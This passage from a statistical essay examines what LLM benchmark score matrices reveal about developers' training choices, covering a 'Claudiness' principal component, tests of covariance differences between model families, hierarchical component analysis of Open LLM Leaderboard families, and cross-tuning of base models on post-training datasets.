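| OSWorld | operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VPCT | predicting simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

The post's writer first interpreted the component as strength in agentic tasks with weakness in vision and perhaps maths. A colleague said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on the component were two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o, and o4-mini.

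That sorting is unlikely to be luck, since the calculation had no information about developers. But it picked out a difference in average profile, like the one that separates P and S from Q and R above. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 sit at the same end despite being far apart in general capability. The result doesn't show that agentic and maths scores trade off against each other from one Claude model to the next, which would be a claim about covariance within a family.

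The sign of a component is arbitrary, so reversing every weight would give an equally good component with OpenAI's models on top. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether Anthropic or OpenAI did something unusual, although the component's name suggests it was Anthropic.

Epoch AI notes that the component matches the public's sense of Anthropic's priorities, and concludes that the company seems to be making Claude this way on purpose. That is plausible, given how much Anthropic has emphasised agentic coding. But Epoch AI came up with this explanation after seeing the result, without first predicting which tests would separate Claude from other models, and a different set of weights might have suggested a different priority just as convincingly. SWE-bench Verified, the most direct test of agentic coding in the data, does not have one of the seven largest weights.

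Imputing missing scores could also make the Claude family's pattern look more consistent than it is. A Claude model's nearest neighbours are probably often other Claude models, in which case the procedure fills gaps in the family's scores with the family's own pattern. A fair parallel analysis would put gaps in the random tables too and fill them in the same way. Doing so could change whether a borderline component passes.

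### Deep and contingent explanations of the general factor

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension explains so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, there are many abilities, each of which takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that do everything, so developers work on everything at once. AI history has examples resembling both the deep world, where early language models trained on ordinary web text beat specialised systems at many language tasks, and the contingent one, where AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else.

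The two worlds produce nearly the same score matrix, but they have opposite implications for inferring training choices. In a purely deep world, the remainder contains only noise and the quirks of individual tests. Emphasising coding would raise every score, so an observer couldn't distinguish it from emphasising maths. In a contingent world, the remainder is a fairly direct record of effort. Much of the general factor also records effort, because it reflects what every developer chose to work on, so removing it hides those shared choices.

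Epoch counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. It considers the industry's heavy spending on specialised data stronger evidence. Even that spending isn't decisive, since developers might buy such data and find that it also improves unrelated skills. A better test would be to check whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model whose training data is secret. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which biases the sample.

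### Does the pattern survive in 2026?

If the component reflects a lasting priority at Anthropic, later Claude models should show it too. Epoch AI's domain indexes allow a partial check. *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability from maths tests alone or software tests alone. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in maths as a typical model with a general index of 160.

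Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reports that the software advantage holds across most generations of Claude, including recent ones. The maths deficit has shrunk to one point or less for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Claude no longer fits the description "bad at maths", since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on a corrected version of FrontierMath, with 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4.

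The contrast with OpenAI was still visible when GPT-6 Astra came out. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra had a general index of 166, a maths index of 170 and a software index of 164. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general index, 164, but a higher software index, 167. These gaps are small, and a domain index can be based on as few as two benchmarks.

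None of this is a rerun of the original PCA, and maths was only a small part of that component. By squared weight, FrontierMath Tier 4 made up about 7% of it, while the four agentic benchmarks made up over half. Two of those four test computer use, and the old ordering may have changed there too, since OpenAI announced Astra as the best model in the world at operating a computer. FrontierMath Tier 4 is also nearly saturated, with Astra scoring 98%. The software advantage is the best-supported part of the pattern because it has held in models released after the original analysis. The wider component, with its weaknesses in maths and vision, looks more like a description of models from 2024 and 2025 than a lasting trait.

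### Why components do not name themselves

In the factor analysis example, every test had a loading of 0.84 on a general factor, and a second factor had loadings of +0.32 for the coding tests and −0.32 for the maths tests. Replacing these two factors with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, gives the coding tests loadings of 0.82 and 0.37 and the maths tests loadings of 0.37 and 0.82. The new loadings reproduce the correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 just as well, so no amount of data from these tests could favour one version over the other. Yet the first version suggests general ability plus a specialisation, while the second suggests a coding skill and a maths skill, with most tests requiring both.

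Statisticians call this change of axes a rotation. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows that in its model, not only a rotation but any invertible matrix can transform the loadings without changing the fit, as long as the skills change to match. PCA settles the ambiguity only by convention, by always choosing the direction with the most variance. There is no reason to expect a developer's training decisions to line up with that direction, and "general capability plus Claudiness" could equally be two overlapping skills, one of them agentic.

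People or other models choose the factors' names. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 propose names, such as "Social & ethical judgment", based on the tasks with the highest loadings. They note that the labels play no part in the calculation. The number of factors is also partly a choice. They kept factors with a variance above 1 and required the set to cover 85% of the total, rather than using parallel analysis, and they don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

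One remedy is to fix the axes in advance with anchors, which are benchmarks that the analyst assumes each measure only one skill. This makes the axes interpretable to the extent that the assumption is right. If formatting affects both an instruction-following test and a maths test, treating each as a measure of one skill will misattribute the effect of formatting to those skills.

### Do richer models predict better?

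If the remainder contains real skills, a statistical model that includes them should predict held-out scores more accurately than one that uses only a single number for general capability. Several recent models of the score matrix allow some version of this test.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposed a structured capabilities model in which parameter count influences several hidden capabilities, which in turn determine benchmark scores, with some measurement error. Kearns used the results of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance in ordinary factor analysis, where it partly tracked model size, but only 41% in the structured capabilities model.

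Kearns attributes the 72% factor to model size and calls it illusory. But a version of the analysis with the logit-style transform and no information about size gave almost the same split, with 41%, 37% and 14% for its three largest factors. The transform therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, so the general factor may partly reflect how one scales the scores. The three factors also start to rise at successively larger model sizes, so they may partly separate easy tasks from hard ones.

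To test prediction, Kearns withheld one task at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and predicted scores on the withheld task for the best-scoring fifth of models. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for components of the kind Ruan and colleagues use and 3.561 for model size alone. The improvement over components was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one task, Temporal sequences.

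Cai and colleagues put families into the model explicitly. The abilities of a language model are

θ = α + βx

where α is a set of family-specific abilities and x contains the logarithms of size and training tokens and the product of the two. Their data covered 285 models in 170 families on 12 benchmarks. They chose four skills with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, and anchored them to tests of maths, instruction following, common sense and logic. Maths ability depended more on the amount of training data, and common sense more on model size. Instruction following depended only weakly on either, as one would expect of a skill that developers mostly add in post-training.

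Cai and colleagues treat a fine-tuned series as a separate family from its base models, so their results can be checked against a known training choice. The Yi-1.5-chat models are versions of Yi-1.5 that their developer tuned for instructions and conversation. In the fitted statistical model, the chat versions had clearly higher ability in instruction following and differed little elsewhere. This matches the known tuning, but the check is an easy one because the anchor for that skill is itself a test of instruction following. In the held-out test, Cai and colleagues fitted the statistical model to smaller language models and predicted scores for larger ones from the same families. Nearly all the 95% prediction intervals contained the actual score, but the intervals were wide for GPQA and for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories.

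Zhu made the most direct comparison between one factor and several, withholding each economic benchmark in turn and predicting it from the other eleven. The factors were re-estimated each time to prevent leakage. With linear prediction methods, using three factors instead of one reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. Two, four or five factors also did better than one, and the advantage extended to the eight other benchmarks, but it reversed with tree-based methods. Parallel analysis kept only one factor from the same table of scores, so a component can fail that test and still carry a modest amount of information. A borderline result such as Claudiness therefore isn't necessarily noise.

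Some analysts instead extend item response theory to several skills and use Bayesian methods to estimate the uncertainty in each one. When only a few percent of the cells in the score table are filled, repeated runs can produce different axes, and the analyst has to add assumptions to make them agree. One natural assumption is that each release in a model family tends to improve on the last. This may help prediction, but it builds a pattern into each family's estimates before the analyst has looked for one.

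Cai and colleagues' model has a related limit because only α differs between families, while the benchmark loadings and the effects of size and data are the same for all. It can therefore represent differences in families' average profiles, but not differences in how their scores covary. PCA on a pooled table has the same limit because it fits one set of components to all the models, even though base-model families may differ in their components.

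## Testing whether scores covary differently across model families

To test whether two families differ in covariance, an analyst has to estimate the covariance in each family and check whether the difference is larger than sampling error would produce. Most statistical tests for this suit studies with dozens or hundreds of subjects, but a developer may have released only six comparable models. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) avoided this shortage in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* by studying base-model families, the largest of which have hundreds of members.

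### Comparing two correlations

The simplest comparison involves one pair of benchmarks and two families. A sample correlation near 1 has a lopsided distribution, because it can fall much further than it can rise. Fisher's transformation removes most of the lopsidedness:

z = ½ × log((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With n independent models, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). The analyst builds a confidence interval around z and converts its endpoints back into correlations with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1), the formula in SAS's *The CORR Procedure*.

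Suppose coding and maths scores have a correlation of 0.9 across six models in one family. Fisher's z is then 1.47, with a standard error of 0.58, so its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 2.60. This corresponds to correlations from 0.33 to 0.99, so six models are too few to tell whether the scores are weakly or almost perfectly correlated.

If the correlation is 0.5 across six models in a second family, its z is 0.55. The gap between the two z values is 0.92, with a standard error of √(1/3 + 1/3), or 0.82, so p is about 0.26. For p to fall below 0.05, the second family's correlation would have to be below about −0.13.

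The number of models needed in each family is

n = 3 + 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (z₁ − z₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the given size.

| True correlations | Models needed per family |
|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 22 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 46 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 116 |

With six models per family, the chance of detecting even the largest of these gaps is only about 20%. A study that detected it would also overestimate it, because the observed gap in z must be at least 1.6 to be detected, and the true gap is 0.92.

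These numbers are optimistic because they assume independent models. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) found that the results of fine-tunes of the same base correlated at about 0.90. Controlling for general capability also reduces the effective sample size by one, so the standard error becomes 1/√(n − 4). For six models and a correlation of 0.9, the interval widens to 0.09–0.99. This is as wide as the interval for five models without the control, and five is the minimum that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* accepts for a correlation between two benchmarks.

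### Comparing whole matrices

Six benchmarks form 15 pairs. If the tests were independent, an analyst who tested each pair at the 5% level would find at least one significant difference between two identical families about 54% of the time. Comparing the whole covariance matrices in a single test is therefore better.

The classical test is Box's M, which compares the determinants of the families' covariance matrices with the determinant of the pooled matrix. *Covariance matrix testing in high dimension using random projections* (2020) points out that the test fails when there are more variables than observations. It also fails when the numbers are equal, as when a family has six models scored on six benchmarks. The six models' deviations from the family average must add up to zero on every benchmark, so the scores vary in at most five dimensions. A determinant measures the volume that the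 scores occupy, which in this case is zero, and the test needs the determinant's logarithm, which is then undefined.

A permutation test avoids determinants. The analyst first subtracts each family's average from its scores, so that differences in average profiles don't affect the result, then calculates the two covariance matrices and sums the squared differences between their entries. Next, the analyst shuffles the family labels many times and recalculates this sum after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a sum at least as large as the original one. *Test of Covariance and Correlation Matrices* (2018) applies such a test to four body measurements of two species of flea beetle and finds a p-value of 0.37, in agreement with Box's M.

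Permutation tests don't assume a normal distribution, but very small families limit them too. There are 924 ways to divide twelve models into two groups of six, but only 20 ways to divide six models into two groups of three. Swapping the family names in any division gives the same sum of differences, so the smallest possible p-value for two families of three is 2/20, or 0.1. The test therefore can't detect a difference at the 5% level, however much the two families' covariances differ.

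The analyst also has to decide which differences to test for. Two covariance matrices can differ because one developer released a wider range of models, even if the correlations are the same. For inferring training choices, a difference in correlations is usually more interesting than one in overall spread. The Python package *scikit-covtest* (2026) includes a test of whether two matrices differ only by a constant multiple. *Testing Hypotheses regarding Covariance and Correlation matrices with the R package CovCorTest* (2025) describes a package that can test covariances or correlations across more than two groups.

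### Comparing component subspaces

Another approach compares the main directions in which models' scores vary. The analyst runs PCA separately on each family's scores, keeps the first few components and measures how closely the subspaces they span coincide. Comparing whole subspaces avoids falsely reporting a difference when two families have the same second and third components in the opposite order.

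If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the weight vectors of the first three components in one family, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are those in the other, Krzanowski's index is

Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)²

The index is 3 when the subspaces are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Biologists use it to compare how traits vary together in different populations. *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance* reports an index of 1.78 out of a possible 2 for mainland and island populations of a eucalyptus species, with a 95% interval from 1.32 to 1.94. Sampling error alone could explain the gap from 2.

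An index for benchmark scores needs an interval too, as well as a baseline. With only six benchmarks, two three-dimensional subspaces chosen at random have an average index of 1.5 out of 3, so an index near 1.5 is no evidence of similarity.

A component's direction is also poorly determined when its variance is close to that of the next component, so a few models can change it. For example, in *CogBattery* (2026), which gave language models cognitive tests, the second factor had a median congruence of 0.94 with the original when the model families were resampled, but the interval ran from 0.42 to 0.995. (Congruence is the cosine between two sets of loadings, so 1 means the same pattern.) *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that leaving out OpenAI's four models lowered the verbosity factor's congruence to 0.61.

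### Multi-group factor analysis and measurement invariance

Permutation tests and subspace distances show that scores covary differently without showing whether the abilities differ or the tests work differently. Multi-group factor analysis tries to separate these explanations. It writes the covariance matrix of family g as

Σ_g = Λ_g Φ_g Λ_gᵀ + Θ_g

Λ_g contains the loadings, Φ_g the variances and covariances of the abilities, and Θ_g the variance unique to each test. If a developer always increases coding and maths training together, the effect should appear in Φ_g. If one family's maths scores depend heavily on following the answer format, the effect should appear in Λ_g.

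Comparing Φ_g between families makes sense only if the tests measure the same abilities in both. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. In the formal definition, which *Position* (2025) applies to comparisons of language models with people, the distribution of scores at a given level of ability must be the same in every group. Analysts test it in steps, adding one restriction at a time:

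| Level | What must be equal across families | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests depend on which abilities | A maths test depends on instruction following in one family only |
| Metric | Loadings | The same gain in maths ability raises a maths score more in one family |
| Scalar | Expected scores at a given ability | One family scores higher at equal ability because it knows the test format |
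| Strict | Variance unique to each test | One family's scores on a test are noisier |

If a restriction makes the statistical model fit much worse, that level of invariance fails. Analysts commonly reject it when the comparative fit index, which is close to 1 for a good fit, drops by more than 0.01. If equal loadings pass this test, an analyst can also require Φ_g to be equal across groups. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) includes this additional test, comparing genders and nationalities on a questionnaire about problematic AI use.

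The method needs many models in every family. Kearns notes that the first factor analysis of language models, which used 29 models, fell short of the usual standards of fit, which its authors attributed to the small sample. Splitting those models into families would make the problem far worse.

Individual questions give an analyst much more data than benchmark totals. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used answers from 1,823 to 5,000 open models on each of five benchmarks. They sorted the models by name into the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families, and estimated each model's abilities without using these labels. Then they looked for questions on which a family did better or worse than its models' estimated abilities predicted.

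Zheng and Yang checked whether such effects were real by splitting the people who had uploaded the models into two halves and repeating the analysis in each. The correlation between the two halves' family effects ranged from 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the benchmark. Chance alone would give a correlation of zero, so the families do differ reproducibly on particular questions.

The practical effect was small for most rankings but large for near-ties. When Zheng and Yang scored models only on the questions with the smallest family effects, between 31% and 47% of the pairs from different families that were within one point of each other swapped places on four of the benchmarks. Far fewer swapped on random subsets of the same length. But no family gained consistently, and an audit of the questions' content found no subject or format that explained the effects. A clear failure of measurement invariance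 therefore does not necessarily point to a training choice.

### Eight base models on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Jin and colleagues began with 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and their scores on six benchmarks: IFEval (instruction following), BIG-Bench Hard or BBH (varied reasoning), the hardest level of MATH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro. Three components explained about 97% of the variance in scores across all the models. The leaderboard often lists another fine-tuned model as a model's base, so they used names, architecture and size to infer the original base, which they could do for 3,360 models.

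They then ran PCA separately on the families of the eight most popular base models and measured the cosine distance between each pair of three-component subspaces, where zero means identical. Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were within 0.03 of one another. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B were only 0.05 apart, but between 0.23 and 0.36 from those five. Qwen2.5-0.5B was far from all the others, including the larger Qwen2.5 models.

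Meta and Alibaba, which make Llama and Qwen, trained their models separately, yet most of these families share almost the same subspace. Meanwhile, two sizes of Qwen2.5 differ widely. The pattern is even clearer in Jin and colleagues' larger comparison of 20 bases. The table gives some of its sharpest contrasts:

| Base model | Relative from the same developer | Distance | Model from another developer | Distance |
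|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.31 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-7B | 0.32 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.04 |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | 0.29 | Mistral-7B | 0.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | 0.22 | Phi-3-14B | 0.01 |

Anyone who guessed a model's developer from these distances would often be wrong. A model's size can affect the distances as much as its developer does, perhaps because small models score so low on hard tests that their scores have little room to vary. Even Llama-3-8B gets only 5% on the MATH benchmark before fine-tuning, and Qwen2.5-0.5B has a sixteenth as many parameters.

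Some of the large distances may also be less meaningful than they look. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B family, the third component explains 6% of the variance and the fourth explains 5%, so chance could easily determine which of them enters the subspace. In the Gemma-2-9B family, the third explains only 2%. If the distance is an average over three angles, two subspaces that match completely in two directions and not at all in the third are 0.33 apart, which is close to most of the large distances. Jin and colleagues give no sampling intervals.

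A prediction test provides firmer evidence that families differ. Jin and colleagues hid some of the scores of models based on Qwen2.5-14B and estimated them once from the family's remaining scores and once from the whole leaderboard. In one version, they left three benchmarks complete and hid half the models' scores on the other three. The family-only estimates were more accurate for 19 of the 20 possible choices of the three complete benchmarks.

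The advantage depended on two tests, IFEval and MATH. When both were complete, the two methods were about equally accurate. When either was incomplete, using only the family reduced the typical error by four to six points or more. This family therefore differs from others mostly in how instruction following and maths relate to everything else, and post-training changes both skills a lot. However, a different average profile could also have helped the family-only method.

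### Hierarchical Component Analysis

Jin and colleagues wanted to know how abilities influence one another within a model family. They assume that the six scores are a linear mixture of three abilities, and that this mixture is the same in every family. They also assume that the abilities have an order in which each can affect only later ones, and that fine-tuning supplies independent sources of variation, each acting directly on a single ability.

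Their algorithm, Hierarchical Component Analysis, works backwards from the scores in three steps.

1. It runs independent component analysis in each family. PCA finds components that are uncorrelated, while this method finds components that are statistically independent, which is possible only if they don't follow a normal distribution. The result for family k is a matrix M_k that converts scores into sources. If the assumptions hold, M_k = B_k H. H converts scores into abilities and is the same for every family. B_k is triangular, because the first source depends only on the first ability, the second on the first two, and so on.

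2. It extracts the abilities one at a time. The row for the first source should point in the same direction in every family, so the algorithm stacks these rows and takes their main direction as the first row of H. It then removes that direction from the rows for the second source, takes the main direction of what is left, and does the same for the third.

3. It finds the order. Independent component analysis doesn't reveal which source comes first, so the algorithm tries all six orders in every family. For four families that makes 1,296 combinations. For each one it estimates H, refits every B_k, and measures how far the recovered sources are from independence. It keeps the combination with the lowest value.

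The inexactness score is based on the share of each recovered source's variance that comes from the other sources. The algorithm averages these shares within each family and reports the highest average. The best score was 0.04, for Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, so in the worst of these families, on average about 4% of a source's variance came from the other sources.

The first ability closely tracked BBH, the second IFEval and the third MATH. Jin and colleagues interpret them as general capability, instruction following and mathematical reasoning, with influence running in that order. The estimated influences were:

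| Base model | General on instruction following | General on maths | Instruction following on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | −0.20 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | −0.22 | 0.54 |

The last column is the most relevant to inferring training choices. It implies that a model scoring ten points higher on instruction following will score about three points higher on maths in the Llama families and almost six points higher in the Qwen families.

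### How well the graph holds up

The four base models are the ones the theory fits best. Jin and colleagues narrowed eight base models to five because those five had similar subspaces, then dropped Qwen2-7B because the fit improved without it. They say their causal conclusions apply only to the remaining four. When they used BBH to predict the first ability in other families, the predictions were very accurate for Llama-2-7B but worse than a constant guess for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

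An inexactness of 0.04 is also a worse fit than it appears, because the score averages squared quantities. In the Llama-3-8B family, whose inexactness was 0.03, the reported covariances imply a correlation of about 0.39 between the second and third sources, which should be independent. The products B_k H also differed from the first step's matrices by 16% to 23%. Jin and colleagues don't report how low a score the search would reach on data with no causal order. Because the search picks the best of 1,296 combinations, it could reach a low score even on such data.

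The name "instruction following" also fits the second ability only loosely, because that ability is a weighted sum of scores in which IFEval has a weight of 0.93 and MATH 0.77. The third ability is almost exactly the MATH score. A positive link from the second to the third would therefore be likely even if IFEval and MATH scores were unrelated.

Two robustness checks gave mixed results. Adding Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B turned the first ability into a trade-off between general reasoning and specialised skills. The second ability still influenced maths, with effects of 0.12 to 0.19 for the Llama families and 0.41 to 0.57 for the Qwen families.

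The other check removed fine-tuned models that scored worse on average than their own base. The worst inexactness rose to 0.13, and the influence of general capability on instruction following in the Qwen2.5-14B family fell from 1.70 to −0.18. The link from instruction following to maths no longer had the same sign in all four families. Removing badly tuned models shouldn't change how abilities influence one another, so the estimates seem to depend heavily on which fine-tunes are in the data.

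### The fine-tuning test

Jin and colleagues also tested directly whether better instruction following improves maths. If it does, fine-tuning models to follow instructions should raise their MATH scores. They fine-tuned four base models on the IFEval prompts, with answers written by GPT-4, and compared scores on all six benchmarks before and after.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MATH before | MATH after |
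|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |

Maths improved for both Qwen models, but not for Llama-3-8B or Gemma-2-9B, which made by far the largest gains in instruction following. Jin and colleagues call the maths gains substantial and count the experiment as evidence for the link, but it supports the link for Qwen at most. According to the graph's weights, the training should have raised the MATH score of Llama-3-8B by about 9 points and that of Qwen2.5-7B by about 12, but the actual gains were 0 and 5.

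Another weakness of the experiment is that training on IFEval's own prompts may improve a model's IFEval score without making it much better at following instructions in general. If so, better general instruction following could still improve maths, even though Llama-3-8B showed no maths gain, and Qwen's gain may have some other cause, such as learning to state answers concisely. Jin and colleagues also point to the higher maths scores of the instruction-tuned versions of all four base models, but those versions had other training too, which may have included maths.

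Even so, the same fine-tuning data affected different base models differently, which is much better evidence than the graph. Cross-tuning extends this comparison by fine-tuning several base models on several datasets.

### What a family's covariance depends on

Jin and colleagues' theory makes it possible to calculate the covariance that a family should have. Let f stand for the abilities of a model, s for its independent sources of variation and x for its scores. For family k,

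f = A_k f + D_k s and x = G f

A_k contains the influences of abilities on one another. D_k is a diagonal matrix that contains the size of the variation from each source, and G converts abilities into scores. Solving the first equation gives f = (I − A_k)⁻¹ D_k s. The sources are independent and have a variance of 1, so the covariance of the scores is

Cov(x) = G (I − A_k)⁻¹ D_k² (I − A_k)⁻ᵀ Gᵀ

(The superscript −T means the inverse transpose.) Two families can share G and still differ in covariance. Abilities may influence one another differently, which is a property of the base model and changes A_k. People may also have made a different selection of fine-tunes, which changes D_k but is not a property of the base model.

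In an invented example, an observer could easily confuse instruction following with maths ability. Suppose each extra point of instruction following raises maths by w points.

| Family | w | Variance of instruction following | Variance of maths from other sources | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.5 | 400 | 100 | 0.71 |
| G | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 0.45 |
| H | 0.25 | 400 | 25 | 0.71 |

In family F, the covariance between instruction following and maths is 0.5 × 400 = 200. The variance of maths is 0.5² × 400 + 100 = 200, so the correlation is 200 / √(400 × 200), or 0.71. Instruction following influences maths just as strongly in family G, but the people who fine-tuned its base model varied instruction following less, and the correlation is much lower. Families F and H have the same correlation, although instruction following influences maths twice as strongly in F as in H.

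In this simple case, dividing the covariance by the variance of instruction following recovers w in all three families, so comparing these slopes is safer than comparing correlations. But the slope is right only if the sources are independent, and in real fine-tuning they may well not be. Instruction following could have no effect on maths in a fourth family, but the people who tune its base might usually add instruction data and maths problems together. This alone could produce variances of 400 and 200 and a covariance of 200, the same covariance matrix as family F's. No test that uses only the covariance matrix can distinguish the two families, however many models they contain.

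Independent component analysis also uses the shape of the score distributions, so it can sometimes distinguish cases that covariance can't. But it assumes that the sources are independent, and the correlation of 0.39 in the Llama-3-8B family shows that this assumption is at best approximate.

Jin and colleagues warn that comparisons of average fine-tuning effects between base models are causal only if the bases received similar kinds of fine-tuning. If researchers prefer Qwen for mathematical work, for example, Qwen's larger maths gains will partly reflect that preference. Fine-tuning habits also change over time. The subspaces for models uploaded in 2023 and in 2024 were 0.26 apart, about as far as Gemma-2-9B is from the Llama and Qwen cluster, while those for 2024 and 2025 were practically identical.

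### A developer family with only a few releases

An observer wants to know about one company's decisions, which D_k describes for a developer family but not for a base-model family, where it describes the habits of hundreds of unrelated people. However, D_k for a developer family mixes post-training choices with changes in pretraining and model size, and A_k may change whenever the developer trains a new base model.

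There are also too few releases to estimate any of this. A covariance matrix for six benchmarks has 21 distinct entries, and six models have only 36 scores between them. Jin and colleagues had more than 150 models for each of their four main bases. They had only 65 and 94 for the two bases they added, and they cite those smaller numbers as a reason for caution about the changed result. Counting several sizes of each release doesn't help much, because models trained with the same recipe reflect the same choices. An analyst would need about 22 independent recipes from each of two developers to reliably detect even a difference as large as that between correlations of 0.9 and 0.5.

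Comparing families' average skill profiles takes far less data than comparing how their scores covary. Suppose two developers each have six independent models, and after adjusting for general capability, their average coding scores differ by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 5 within each family. An ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.006. Cai and colleagues also compare averages when they estimate the probability that one family is inherently better than another at a given skill. For closed models with a handful of releases, an observer can realistically test whether one developer's models are unusually good at coding, but not whether their coding and maths scores move together in an unusual way.

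## Separating pretraining effects from post-training effects

An observer may be able to show that one developer's models are unusually good at coding, but can't tell from the scores which stage of training made them so. The developer may have concentrated on coding in reinforcement learning, or put more code into the pretraining corpus. Each developer applies its own post-training to its own base model, so the two causes are always confounded. Before crediting the difference to post-training, a researcher has to show that it doesn't come from the base model. The most direct method is cross-tuning, in which every base model is fine-tuned on every post-training dataset.

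### A two-by-two example

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes two base models on two datasets and scores all four results on one benchmark.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Base B | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Mean | 50 | 57 | 53.5 |

The base effect is the difference between the row means, 65 − 42 = 23 points. The data effect is the difference between the column means, 57 − 50 = 7 points. The interaction measures how much the data effect depends on the base. Switching from dataset 1 to dataset 2 adds 4 points on base A and 10 points on base B, so the interaction is 6 points.

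Suppose that A's developer used only dataset 1 and B's developer used only dataset 2. Outsiders see scores of 40 and 70. The gap is the base effect plus the data effect, 23 + 7 = 30, but the two scores fit any other split equally well, including one in which the bases are identical and post-training accounts for the whole gap. If the developers had swapped datasets, outsiders would see 44 and 60. The gap would be 23 − 7 = 16, and the weaker model would have the better dataset.

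Because of the interaction, neither developer would gain exactly 7 points by switching datasets. Some interactions disappear when the analyst changes the scale of the scores, but this one remains on the logit scale, where dataset 2 adds 0.16 to base A's score and 0.44 to base B's.

Training the same base on the same data twice gives slightly different models, because a random seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Each cell therefore needs several runs. With three runs per cell and a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the base and data effects each have a standard error of 1.7 points, and the interaction has one of 3.5. The base effect of 23 points and the data effect of 7 are then clear, but the interaction of 6 could still be due to chance.

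### Crossing OLMo and T5

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used this design to trace the origin of cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of some equipment to allocate to a project. In a second version, they first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. If that irrelevant number raised the answer, the model had an anchoring bias. They scored 32 biases this way, from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no bias.

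Itzhak and colleagues trained two base models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and Google's T5-11B, on each of two datasets. One was Tulu-2, a set of conversations, which OLMo's developers had originally used. The other was Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format, which T5's developers had used. They trained each combination with three seeds, which gave them twelve models.

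The seeds made a large difference to some biases. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Averaged over all 32 biases, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.10 for OLMo with Tulu-2 and 0.13 for T5 with Flan. The researchers treat any score within 0.088 of zero as no bias. The same models' total MMLU scores stayed within about a point of each other, so seeds are less of a problem for work with benchmark totals than for studies of behaviour.

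To compare the influence of base and data, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked which grouping of the points was tighter. The silhouette score measures this. If a is a model's average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the other group, its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all models is near 1 for compact, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap completely.

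| Grouping | Silhouette | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
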